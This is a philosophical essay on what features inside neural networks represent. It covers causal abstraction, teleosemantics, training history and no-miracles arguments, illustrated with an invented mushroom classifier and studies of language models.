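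In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied models with between 124 million and 176 billion parameters and found that a model often gets from a country to its capital by adding a vector to the residual stream. In an invented example with two units, Poland is at (1, 2), Warsaw at (4, 3), China at (2, 5) and Beijing at (5, 6). Adding (3, 1) takes Poland to Warsaw and China to Beijing. If Beijing were at (6, 4), the same addition would miss it. One vector can work for many countries only if each capital lies in roughly the same direction and at roughly the same distance from its country, so a network that relies on such a vector relies on a relation between its states.

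They found similar additions for putting words into the past tense and for capitalising them. Models used this mechanism when they had to recall an answer from training, but not when they could copy it from the prompt. A model can therefore name the right capital without using the addition. Even when it does use the addition, its states could represent either cities or the names of cities, because the vector leads to the right word in both cases.

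### Causal abstraction

The interventions so far test one feature at a time. With causal abstraction, researchers test a whole algorithm that a network might be carrying out. They write the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and assign a part of the network to each variable. Then they check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the part assigned to it:

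1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has on the source.
3. Run the network on the base, but patch the part assigned to that variable with its activations on the source.
4. Compare the two outputs.

The share of cases in which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose an algorithm for the mushroom classifier has one variable, *red cap*, and outputs "poisonous" if it is true. If we assign u to this variable, the accuracy is 100%. In a second algorithm, the variable is whether the mushroom is poisonous. After a patch, the network's output depends on the source's cap colour, while the second algorithm's output depends on whether the source is poisonous. If we use every photograph as the source equally often, the two outputs agree 90% of the time. *Red cap* therefore scores higher on the test,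 but only because u is a function of cap colour, which we already knew from the correlations.

A third algorithm uses the variable *judged poisonous* and sets it to true whenever the cap is red. It also scores 100%, because the method compares values and effects, and this algorithm differs from the first only in the name of its variable.

Features in real networks may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, φ, a reversible function that describes a layer's activations in new coordinates. They apply φ, swap the coordinates assigned to a variable, and apply the inverse of φ to get back to ordinary activations. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to adjust φ until the patched network's outputs match those of the algorithm. They allowed only linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction does not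 require linearity.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this restriction matters a great deal. If φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Finite texts are an example.
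2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The theorem covers only interventions that use values which some input could produce.

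The proof works roughly as follows. By the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input, so we can define φ to put the value of any variable in one coordinate and the rest of the information in the others. Swapping that coordinate usually creates a combination that no real input produces. We can therefore map this combination to any activations we like, and we choose ones that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. In effect, φ contains a list of the right outputs for every possible swap. The argument is similar to Newman's, since a perfect match is easy to get if we can choose the mapping freely.

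Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They prove that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights, but they accept that the second or third can fail in some settings. The mushroom classifier violates the fifth assumption because it misclassifies 100 photographs. It would satisfy that assumption if we redefined its task as detecting red caps.

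They also tested whether gradient descent can find such maps. In one experiment, a small network received four lists of four numbers and had to decide whether the first two lists matched if and only if the last two did. With linear maps, an algorithm that compares each pair separately aligned well with the early layers but much less well with the third layer. With non-linear maps, it aligned almost perfectly with every layer. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights. But an algorithm that only copied the first list into a variable stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they used, so a map that exists in theory can still be hard to find.

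Another experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to continue a text like "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" with "Ana". The algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect alignment throughout training, although the model only began to succeed at the task at around step 3,000.

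The theorem doesn't predict these results, because the untrained models fail the task and so violate the fifth assumption. The results are in one way more worrying than the theorem, because an untrained model can't be carrying out an algorithm for a task it can't do. Much of what the test appeared to find in the model must therefore have come from the map. Powerful probes raise the same problem.

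### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own, as one would expect if they were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they can't justify it formally, and in some cases the linear maps scored higher than the model itself. Linear maps would also miss anything a network encodes non-linearly. Researchers who allow more complex maps have to trade accuracy against complexity, and nobody has found a principled way to do so.

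Another option is to test the map on new cases. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. This seems to be the most promising reply, since a map that fails on new names probably doesn't capture how the model tracks names in general. But the new cases have to differ in the right way, because the same kind of map did well on new sentences when the names were familiar.

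Even a successful patch may not work through the part of the network researchers have in mind. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that swapping activations in a subspace can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway. Wu and colleagues replied that such cases may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how causation is defined.

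None of these restrictions guarantees a single answer. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that several circuits can account for the same network's behaviour, that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it. So a researcher who finds that an algorithm with a variable for poison fits a network still has to test algorithms with other variables. If another algorithm predicts a different output after some patch, running that patch can rule out one of the two. *Red cap* and *judged poisonous* predict the same output after every patch to u, so patching u cannot distinguish them.

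## Whether training and success fix what a feature represents

Interventions show what a feature does in a network, but not what counts as success. Several philosophers have tried to determine content from whether behaviour succeeds or fails, or from the history that produced it.

### Success semantics

The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey's "Facts and Propositions" (1927), which uses an example similar to the mushroom classifier. A chicken avoids caterpillars of a certain kind. Avoiding them is useful to the chicken if and only if they are poisonous, and Ramsey suggested that the chicken therefore believes they are poisonous. Nanay points out in *Success semantics* (2012) that Ramsey meant this only for simple beliefs that nobody puts into words. J. T. Whyte extended it to all beliefs in 1990. In his version, a belief and a desire together cause an action, and the belief's truth condition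 is whatever guarantees that the action will fulfil the desire, whichever desire it is.

The phrase "whichever desire it is" matters because a person's various desires help to distinguish one belief from another. Suppose someone believes that a mushroom is poisonous. She leaves it if she wants a safe dinner and picks it if she wants to kill rats. Both actions succeed if the mushroom is poisonous, whatever its colour. If she had believed only that it was red, she would have acted on this belief when she wanted something red for a display. The classifier has no desires and only one response to u, so we have to get a standard of success from somewhere else. As with the two mushroom-sorting robots, different standards can give u different contents.

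Nanay discusses two objections to Whyte. The first is that an action usually depends on several beliefs, so no single belief guarantees its success. The standard reply treats the beliefs like unknowns in simultaneous equations. Each belief contributes to many actions, alongside different beliefs each time, and its content is what it contributes to the success of all of them. The second objection is that an action based on true beliefs can still fail because of an unknown obstacle. You may be right that the cookies are in the cupboard but find it locked. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. But people often act when they think they only have a chance of success, so they don't need this belief. And if we define it as whatever further belief would guarantee success, the theory becomes true by definition.

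Nanay therefore limits the theory to the simple states that directly guide actions. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that this revision and another by Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel leave the theory's problems unsolved. The objection about obstacles is less serious for u, because its activation leads directly to an output. The main difficulty in applying the theory to u is that the theory doesn't specify where the standard of success comes from.

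### Teleosemantics and the frog

Teleosemantics takes the standard from history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts, since it kept their ancestors alive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops is malfunctioning. In the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if Z results from X being there and X is there because it does Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample that Wright accepts, in which a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through and continues because it does so, but carrying current isn't its function. Most later theories of function require a process of selection.

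Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske, Karen Neander and David Papineau used functions of this kind to explain content, and treated misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction. Frogs that snapped at small dark moving things survived because many of those things were food. A frog that snaps at an inedible pellet doesn't get food, which is what selection favoured snapping for. The function therefore provides a standard by which the frog can be wrong, which a correlation alone could not.

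However, the flies that frogs swallowed were also small, dark, moving and nutritious. Jerry Fodor objected in 1990 that an appeal to selection leaves open whether the frog's state represents flies, nutritious things, or small, dark, moving things. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to answer him and reports an apparent consensus that none is convincing.

Different versions of teleosemantics give different answers about what the frog's state represents. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), Papineau discusses monkeys that respond to each other's calls. The hearers' behaviour determines a call's truth condition, which is the circumstance in which that behaviour would be appropriate. On this approach, the frog's state represents food, because snapping is appropriate when there is food. Neander looks at causes instead. In her theory, according to Collier's *Seeing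 Past Causes*, a state has the content F if and only if its function is to be caused by F. An object's size, darkness and movement trigger the frog's state, but its nutritional value doesn't, so Neander's approach suggests that the content is *small dark moving thing*.

The same dispute arises for u. A mushroom's poison has no effect on the photograph, so u can't have the function of being caused by poison, but it could have the function of being caused by red caps or of covarying with poison. The consumer of u responds by outputting "poisonous", which is appropriate only if the mushroom is poisonous.

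### Shea's task functions

It isn't obvious that parts of a network have functions. Neander's definition of a biological function refers to ancestors and genes. Other theories allow learning to create functions, and Justin Garson argues that selection requires only that some items last longer than others, even if none reproduces. Gradient descent doesn't quite fit Garson's account either, because it gradually changes one set of weights instead of choosing among many.

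Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) starts from a broader idea, the stabilisation of behaviour. As Williams explains, three processes can produce it. Natural selection can spread a tendency to seek food through a population. The tendency can also persist by keeping the individual alive. Or feedback can reinforce it, when an animal learns to repeat what was rewarding. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of the same kind helped to stabilise the behaviour that produces it. Producing such outcomes is the system's task function, or task. A state's content depends on which correlation or resemblance the system exploits to perform its task.

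In the mushroom classifier, training stabilised the response "poisonous" to an active u because this response was right for 450 of the 500 red mushrooms. If red mushrooms had been poisonous no more often than others, the response would have been useless and training wouldn't have produced it. So u's correlation with poison explains the success, and its correlation with red caps contributes only because red caps correlate with poison. This gives us a reason to say that u represents poison, which interventions on u could not give us.

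### What training rewards in a language model

Training a language model to predict the next token rewards probable text. Suppose 90% of the texts that contain "The capital of Poland is" continue with "Warsaw" and 10% with "Kraków". The loss on each text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual continuation. A model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 and "Kraków" 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.47 bits. A model that reverses those probabilities has an average loss of about 3 bits. Neither calculation uses the fact that Warsaw is the capital.

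Williams imagines that Poland's capital moves from Warsaw to Kraków but few people have heard the news. Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". That answer now fails if the model's task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if the task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

He uses the model's training history to decide between these tasks. A model trained only on next-token prediction has the task of producing probable text. Many models are also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to get high ratings from that network. Developers may instruct people to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, so this training can give a model the task of answering truthfully.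 Two models could then produce the answer "Warsaw" in the same way, but only one of them would fail at its task.

A model's overall task alone doesn't determine what its internal states represent. When continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography, a model trained only on prediction might first represent the correct capital and then replace it with a likely mistake, or it might rely on word statistics throughout. To find out which, Williams suggests adjusting a layer's activations to match either the real geography or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves the model's performance more. Better performance means giving likely tokens a higher probability if the model was trained only on prediction, or giving more true answers if it was trained with human feedback. The conclusion about what the model uses could therefore depend on which measure applies.

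Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023 with the language models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities, then pushed the activations for a city towards or away from those the probe associated with its true position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only a little. Williams's first reservation is that neither model had received human feedback, so by his account the experiment should have measured how probable the answers were, not whether they were true. His second is that the experiment did not test the rival match with word statistics.

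### Three standards for the mushroom classifier

The mushroom classifier's outputs can succeed by at least three standards: they can match the training label, be true of the mushroom, or help users eat the edible mushrooms and avoid the poisonous ones. These standards agree on all 1,000 photographs because every training label is correct and users need correct answers about poison.

They disagree in cases that don't occur in the training set. In the examples below, the cap is red and the output is "poisonous":

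| Mushroom | Matches the label | True of the mushroom | Helps the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible, but labelled poisonous by mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Poisonous, but labelled edible by mistake | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisonous and labelled correctly, but the users always cook it, which destroys the poison | Yes | Yes | No |

The corresponding contents for u are *labelled poisonous*, *poisonous* and *unsafe for the users*. Under all three, u was wrong about the 50 red edible mushrooms, so we can know how often u misrepresented something in training without knowing what it represents.

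### Choosing among the standards

One way to choose is to ask what would have happened if the labels had been wrong. Suppose that during training the network output a probability q that a mushroom was poisonous, where

q = σ(wu + b)

Here w is the weight on u, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 if the label is "poisonous" and 0 if it is "edible". With the usual loss, gradient descent changes w in proportion to

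(y − q)u

If u is 1 and q is 0.7, a "poisonous" label raises w in proportion to 0.3, and an "edible" label lowers it in proportion to 0.7. For a given photograph and label, the change in w is the same whether or not the mushroom is poisonous. If the labels had been wrong, the network would have learned to reproduce them, which favours the view that the feature represents *labelled poisonous*.

But we could also assume that the annotators are always right. If different mushrooms had been poisonous, the annotators would then have given different labels, and the network would have learned something else. So poison also helps explain the weights, through its effect on the labels. The first comparison assumes that the nearest cause of the weight updates determines the content, while the second allows a more distant cause to do so. This is the distance problem again, now applied to the causal chain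 from the mushroom to the feedback. Always choosing the nearest cause gives odd results in biology. Snapping helped frogs survive because energy reached their cells, but hardly anyone would say that the state that triggers a snap represents that energy.

Williams distinguishes next-token training from training with human feedback by what causes the weight updates. He argues that the probability of words drives the updates in next-token training, because they are the same whether or not the most likely continuation is true, and that the truth or quality of the answers drives them in training with human feedback. But human feedback doesn't correct a false answer either if the people giving it believe that answer. Facts about the world also help to explain the updates in next-token training, since people would have written "Kraków" if it had always been Poland's capital.

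Unlike the people who wrote the training texts, however, people who give feedback respond to the model's own answers and can mark one down because it is false. This may justify saying that human feedback gives a model the task of producing answers that people *judge* to be true. But we can conclude that its task is to produce true answers only if we take the same step from labels to facts that was in doubt for the mushroom classifier.

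A more direct answer is to appeal to the developers' intentions. If they wanted to detect poison, wrong labels would be faults in the data. But they had intentions only about the outputs, and probably didn't know that u would exist. Their intentions may also differ from those of other people, such as a buyer who wants food that is safe to eat when the developer may want a high score on a test set.

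Intentions are also states with content, so a theory that relies on them can't explain how anything has content at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a non-circular theory must therefore use functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions. The circularity matters less to someone who already accepts that human minds have content and only wants to know what the parts of an artefact represent, but u's content would then come from people outside the network.

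### Reliable failure

Yetman objects to any requirement that representations lead to success. If you align a map of Toronto opposite to your compass and make only half the right turns it indicates, you will reliably fail to reach your destination, but you still have a map of Toronto. His own conditions therefore require robust behaviour instead of success.

Historical theories can accommodate this case. People made maps like yours because such maps had helped others find their way, and your misuse doesn't change that. Similarly, if someone swapped the classifier's two outputs after training, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 10%, but u would keep the content it got from training. A network trained from the start to give wrong answers would succeed by the standard of its loss, and it would still need information about poison to do so. Yetman's objection works better against theories based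 only on present success. Even there, the random turns weaken his example, because someone who turns at random will usually get lost without a map too. The reversed compass is a better case, since the map then helps explain where you end up.

In 1996, Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a different worry, that such theories link content too closely to success for content to explain success. If "u is accurate" just meant that the response to u succeeds, we would explain nothing by saying that the response succeeded because u was accurate. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* replies that attributions of content can explain success well, but only if content and success are linked. Defenders of historical theories can also give a simpler reply. These theories define content by past successes, so a state's accuracy can help explain a new success.

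### Identical networks with different histories

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggests that interpretability researchers should find out what training optimised an activation vector for, as well as what the vector does. One commenter on the post objects that people aren't talking about a history of optimisation when they call a perception mistaken. If you take a cow at night for a horse, you are mistaken because you expect to see a horse when you shine a light on it. If you thought the light was equally likely to show brown fur or black-and-white patches, *horse or cow at night* might be an accurate description of what your state means.

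This proposal makes u's content depend on how the network expresses its answer. Suppose the network outputs a probability of 0.9 for every red mushroom. Since 450 of the 500 are poisonous, its predictions are right on average, and we have no reason to attribute an error to u. If the network instead outputs "poisonous" for each one, 50 of its predictions are wrong. The training set and u's response to it are the same in both cases.

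The best-known objection to historical theories is Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. The copy behaves just like the person, but it has no history of selection or learning, so on a historical theory its states have no content. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts this for a newly created Swampman, but thinks its states can acquire content later, as it learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure.

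A copy of a trained network differs from Swampman because its weights come from the original's training. The equivalent of Swampman would be a network whose random starting weights happened to equal the trained ones. Without further training, this network would never learn from feedback, so that part of Shea's reply wouldn't apply. But persistence can also stabilise behaviour. If people keep the network because it is usually right about poison, and delete others that aren't, its success helps explain why it still exists.

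Histories can also differ without any such accident. A second developer could train the same kind of network to detect red caps and get exactly the same weights, with the outputs named "red" and "not red". On a historical theory, u misrepresents 50 mushrooms in the first network and none in the second. No probe or patch could reveal this difference, because the networks are identical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of teleosemantics tend to accept that physical replicas can differ in what their states refer to. If they are right, interpretability researchers can't always determine content from the weights and activations alone, and may also need to know the training data, the loss and where the labels came from.

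### Whether teleosemantics presupposes representation

Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that teleosemantics can't explain how a physical system first comes to have representations. Natural selection doesn't presuppose content, but teleosemantics applies only to states that later processes already use to guide behaviour in the right way. Wu thinks a system organised like this already uses content, so the theory starts after the change it would have to explain.

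Wu accepts that all explanations leave something unexplained. Classical geneticists, for example, could explain inheritance without knowing what genes were made of. But genetic replication can't explain how the first replicator appeared, and Wu thinks it is a similar mistake to use selected representations to explain the first representation. Wu applies this argument to teleosemantics and four other approaches to the mind, but does not claim that any of them is wrong about the questions it was designed to answer. For teleosemantics, that question is what determines the content of a state in a system that already represents things.

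A defender of teleosemantics could reply by describing the mushroom classifier without assuming that u represents anything. Its weights start random, a formula changes them according to the labels, and eventually an active u causes the output "poisonous". The defender can then claim that having a content *is* having the right kind of history and effects. Wu would answer that a physical description doesn't explain why such states count as representations. This objection seems to me too demanding, since it would apply equally to any theory that explains content in terms of something else. But the defender still has to say which effects count as use, because almost every activation in a network affects something.

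### The training history of real features

If content depends on history, researchers need to study how features develop. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this with two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of each model at seven points in its training, from step 0 to step 143,000, and matched latents from one point to the next by how well their activations correlated. A latent counted as a persistent carrier if it remained stable in at least four of the six snapshots after step 0. They found 51 carriers in the smaller model and 49 in the larger.

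Most carriers formed early. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 37 of the 51 and 29 of the 49 were present, although the smaller model still predicted text badly. Stecher and colleagues then removed whole groups of latents at once and measured how much the loss rose, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits):

| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
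| Similarly broad latents that were less persistent | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow latents | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The persistent carriers mattered most in both models, but in the smaller one the 95% confidence intervals for the two broad groups overlap (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90). The carriers that mattered more were also harder to interpret. In the smaller model, removing the 19 carriers without reasonably clear labels, many of which responded to encoding errors and fragments of characters, raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the other 32 raised it by only 0.001.

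Stecher and colleagues propose that selection largely determines the carriers in the first 1% of training, and that the rest of training adjusts their directions. Replacing the carriers' final directions with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model, about as much as removing the carriers entirely. What activates a carrier thus seems to settle long before its direction does. The content of these features may therefore have settled very early if it depends on what activates them, but much later if it depends on how later layers use their directions.

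However, they use "function" to mean a latent's pattern of activations, which differs from its meaning in teleosemantics. Their evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, so it doesn't establish why the carriers persisted. Broad latents may persist because they are active on so much text, whatever they represent. About a third of the carriers were already weakly active at step 0, before training had changed any weights. Training can't explain why those carriers first appeared, although it may explain why they lasted.

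To show that a feature has a function in Shea's sense, researchers must show that training kept it because of a particular effect. They could retrain the mushroom classifier on photographs in which red caps no longer correlate with poison. If u no longer formed, or the network stopped using it, that would be evidence that the correlation with poison had stabilised its use. But if the labels were still correct, red caps would no longer correlate with the label "poisonous" either, so the loss of either correlation could explain the result. Researchers would need some mislabelled photographs to separate these explanations, and the formula for the weight updates already implies that the network would follow the labels.

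## Whether successful prediction shows that a network represents the world

Successful prediction can be evidence about what is inside a network even if it does not help determine what the network's features represent. If a network correctly predicts the shapes of proteins that nobody has measured, it is natural to think that something in it corresponds to real proteins. Philosophers of science have long made this kind of argument about scientific theories. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies it to neural networks.

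### The no-miracles argument

Scientific realists believe that our best theories are approximately true, even about things that nobody can see, such as electrons. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Scientific theories are extremely successful at predicting things that nobody had yet observed.
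2. If the theories were far from the truth, this success would be a miracle.
3. We should prefer an explanation that doesn't need a miracle.
4. So our best theories are approximately true, and the things they posit are real.

The predictions have to be new because one can fit some formula to almost any existing data. In 1846, for example, Urbain Le Verrier worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers found Neptune close to that position. But his calculation also relied on the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the sun, and Neptune turned out not to fit it. So the calculation's success didn't show that each of its assumptions was true. Likewise, a network's success may be good evidence that much of its processing is accurate without being good evidence about any one feature.

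### From theories to networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat networks like theories, since both condense data into something that yields predictions about new cases. Networks recognise images, play Go and write code very well. They argue that this success would be miraculous if the networks' representations and computations didn't at least roughly correspond to entities and laws in the training data, and thus in the world, so we have reason to believe that they do. They suggest that this correspondence could also explain why the representations of different networks converge, if they do.

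A network can predict its data well without representing the things in the world that the data describe. Suppose one camera took all the photographs of poisonous mushrooms and none of the others, and it left a dark line along the edge of each picture. A network that detects the line would classify every new photograph from the same collection correctly. The line is real and explains the network's success, but nothing in the network corresponds to mushrooms. The success of our mushroom classifier can likewise be explained whether u represents red caps or poison.

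The second premise is therefore the weak point, because a network can succeed by relying on a real regularity other than the one we have in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". We need to know how often networks succeed in these ways.

### From a successful interpretation to a faithful one

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the argument a second time, now about researchers' explanations of a network. They call the ideal explanation of a network's behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned, its *ur-explanation*. An interpretation is behaviourally faithful if it predicts the network's outputs. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it gives for each layer also closely match the network's activations. The second argument, which they call NMA², runs as follows:

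1. The first no-miracles argument gives us reason to believe that a successful network contains representations, and so has an ur-explanation.
2. Suppose that an interpretation predicts the relevant information in the activations at every layer, and that interventions show these activations to be representations by Harding's criteria.
3. It would be a remarkable coincidence if such interpretations were routinely wrong about how the network works.
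4. So the interpretation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

This seems right as a reason to prefer interpretations that get the intermediate steps right, since an interpretation that predicts only outputs has many more rivals. But *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) opens with two studies, one by Chughtai and colleagues and one by Stander and colleagues, that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, but they proposed inconsistent mechanisms, so at least one must be wrong in some respect despite appearing successful.

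Defenders of NMA² can reply that the standard of success was too low. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves warn that the statistical tests in use may be much too weak to establish faithfulness. They also propose criteria for choosing between explanations. One is *fruitfulness*, the probability that an explanation gives to data that researchers didn't have when they came up with it. Another is that an explanation should be hard to vary. They make this precise with the quantity

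log P(data | E) − k(E)

where E is the explanation and k(E) measures its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers this quantity. If someone rescues an explanation by adding an exception for each activation it got wrong, the fit improves but the complexity grows too.

These criteria can help us choose between rival accounts of a network's mechanism, but they help less with rival accounts of what a feature represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that ur-explanations are unique, but this would give us at most a unique account of the computation, and that account is the same whether u represents red caps or poison.

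### The base-rate objection

Colin Howson argued in 2000 that the no-miracles argument is invalid even if we grant its premises. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, explains the objection with a medical test. One person in 1,000 has a disease. The test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If we test 1,000 people at random, we can expect one true positive and about 50 false ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 2% chance of having the disease, although the test sounds reliable.

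Success is like a positive test for truth. Let T mean that a theory is approximately true and S that it makes successful predictions. By Bayes' theorem,

P(T | S) = P(S | T)P(T) / [P(S | T)P(T) + P(S | not T)P(not T)]

The premises of the no-miracles argument say that P(S | T) is high and P(S | not T) is low. They don't say anything about P(T), the probability of truth before we learn of the success. For a network, we can let T mean that its features correspond to the things we think they do. Suppose P(S | T) is 0.95 and P(S | not T) is 0.05:

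| Probability of correspondence before we know of the success | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Someone who starts out thinking such networks are rare can therefore accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. If we assume a higher starting probability, we assume part of what the argument was supposed to prove. Howson (2013) argues in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* that an attempt to rescue the argument fails for the same reason.

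### The repair by Dawid and Hartmann

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann reply that Howson reconstructed only part of the argument. As Nyström explains, they distinguish an argument about one successful theory from an argument about how *often* the theories in a field succeed. The frequency of success tells us something about P(T), because

P(S) = P(S | T)P(T) + P(S | not T)P(not T)

Let P(S) be the probability that a theory succeeds and P(T) the probability that it is true. If false theories succeed with probability at most k, then P(T) is at least P(S) − k. So if theories succeed more often than false theories would, some of them must be true.

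Take the same numbers as before, and suppose that 23% of the networks in some field succeed. Then

P(T) = (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.20

and the probability of correspondence for a network that succeeds is 0.95 × 0.20 / 0.23, or about 83%. The success rate didn't have to be high. If true theories always succeed, it only has to be more than twice P(S | not T) for a successful theory to be more likely true than not.

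This repair looks logically sound but is hard to apply. Anyone using it has to decide what counts as a theory, a success and a field, and some critics think that nobody could count or fairly sample all the theories scientists have considered. Networks are easier to count in principle, since each training run leaves records, but developers tend to publish only the runs that worked. Suppose a team trains 1,000 networks, none of which has the right internal structure, and 5% succeed anyway. If the team publishes only those 50, outsiders see a success rate of 100%.

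In *An argument against global no miracles arguments* (2018), Boge objects to carrying over a success rate to a new theory at all. Nyström discusses an example in which some weather forecasters in ancient Greece have been fairly successful. Boge doubts that this gives us a reason to trust an unknown forecaster just because she also talks about the weather. Nyström argues that Boge's challenges don't undermine the logical validity of the repair. In practice, though, we still have to find a comparable group. The success of networks that predict how proteins fold, for instance, may be a poor guide to a network that sorts mushrooms.

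A more serious difficulty for networks is that the repair assumes P(S | not T) is small. If P(S | not T) is 0.20 instead of 0.05, the same success rate of 23% gives a P(T) of only 0.04, and the probability of correspondence after a success falls from 83% to about 17%. This probability depends mostly on how often networks succeed without the structure we attribute to them, and we can't find that out by counting successes.

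### Whether the argument applies to AI at all

In 2024, some philosophers argued that the no-miracles argument for AI is as good as the original, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other. They did not claim that either was sound.

They had to adapt the argument because networks differ from theories in several ways. A theory can be true or false because it can be stated in sentences, but a network contains none. They therefore replaced approximate truth with accuracy, which a map can have even though it contains few sentences. Some accounts of scientific representation also require a scientist who intends a model to stand for something. They replied that on other accounts, brain states get their content without anyone's intentions, and they saw no reason why those accounts couldn't cover networks. Since it may be impossible to pick out a single theory inside a network, they applied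 the argument to all the machinery that produces its predictions.

Their main example was AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 competition, its median error for protein backbones was 0.96 ångström (about the width of an atom), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. Developers trained it until it predicted well, which explains how we came to have such a network. But this doesn't explain why the network as it now is gets new proteins right, because a copy that appeared by accident would predict just as well.

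The answer about intentions shows only that networks *could* have content, since the theories it appeals to disagree about which content a state has. *Explaining AI's successes* (April 2026) moved to a weaker conclusion, which it presents as more plausible than the earlier one. Success now supports only the existence of *quasi-representations*, which are states that would count as representations if they were about anything. Even an anti-realist could accept that the paper's example, the weather-forecasting AI system GraphCast, has quasi-representations. The strength of this conclusion seems right to me. It also fits u, since we can explain the classifier's success by saying that u varies with something useful and that the output depends on u, without deciding what u is about.

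### A map of New York

Whether P(S | not T) is small is partly an empirical matter. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for networks that predict well without having the right structure. They trained transformers on taxi journeys in New York, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The models then produced routes between pairs of places that had not occurred together in training. The next turns they predicted were nearly always legal. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the routes had streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over others.

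A simple case shows why legal turns are such weak evidence of a map. Imagine a town with n streets running north to south and n running east to west, and a model that picks one of the four directions at random without keeping track of where it is. It makes an illegal move only when it tries to leave the town at the edge. If it is equally often at each crossing, the share of legal moves is

1 − 1/n

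The model's score rises with the size of the town, from 90% with 10 streets each way to 99% with 100, even though the model has no information about its location.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. Two routes that lead to the same crossing, with the same destination, have the same legal continuations, but if they lead to different situations, some continuation is legal after only one of them. This is the idea behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which computer scientists use to define the states of simple machines. A model that keeps track of its location should treat routes to the same place alike and routes to different places differently. Both tests are necessary because the random model in our town treats all routes alike and would pass the first test perfectly.

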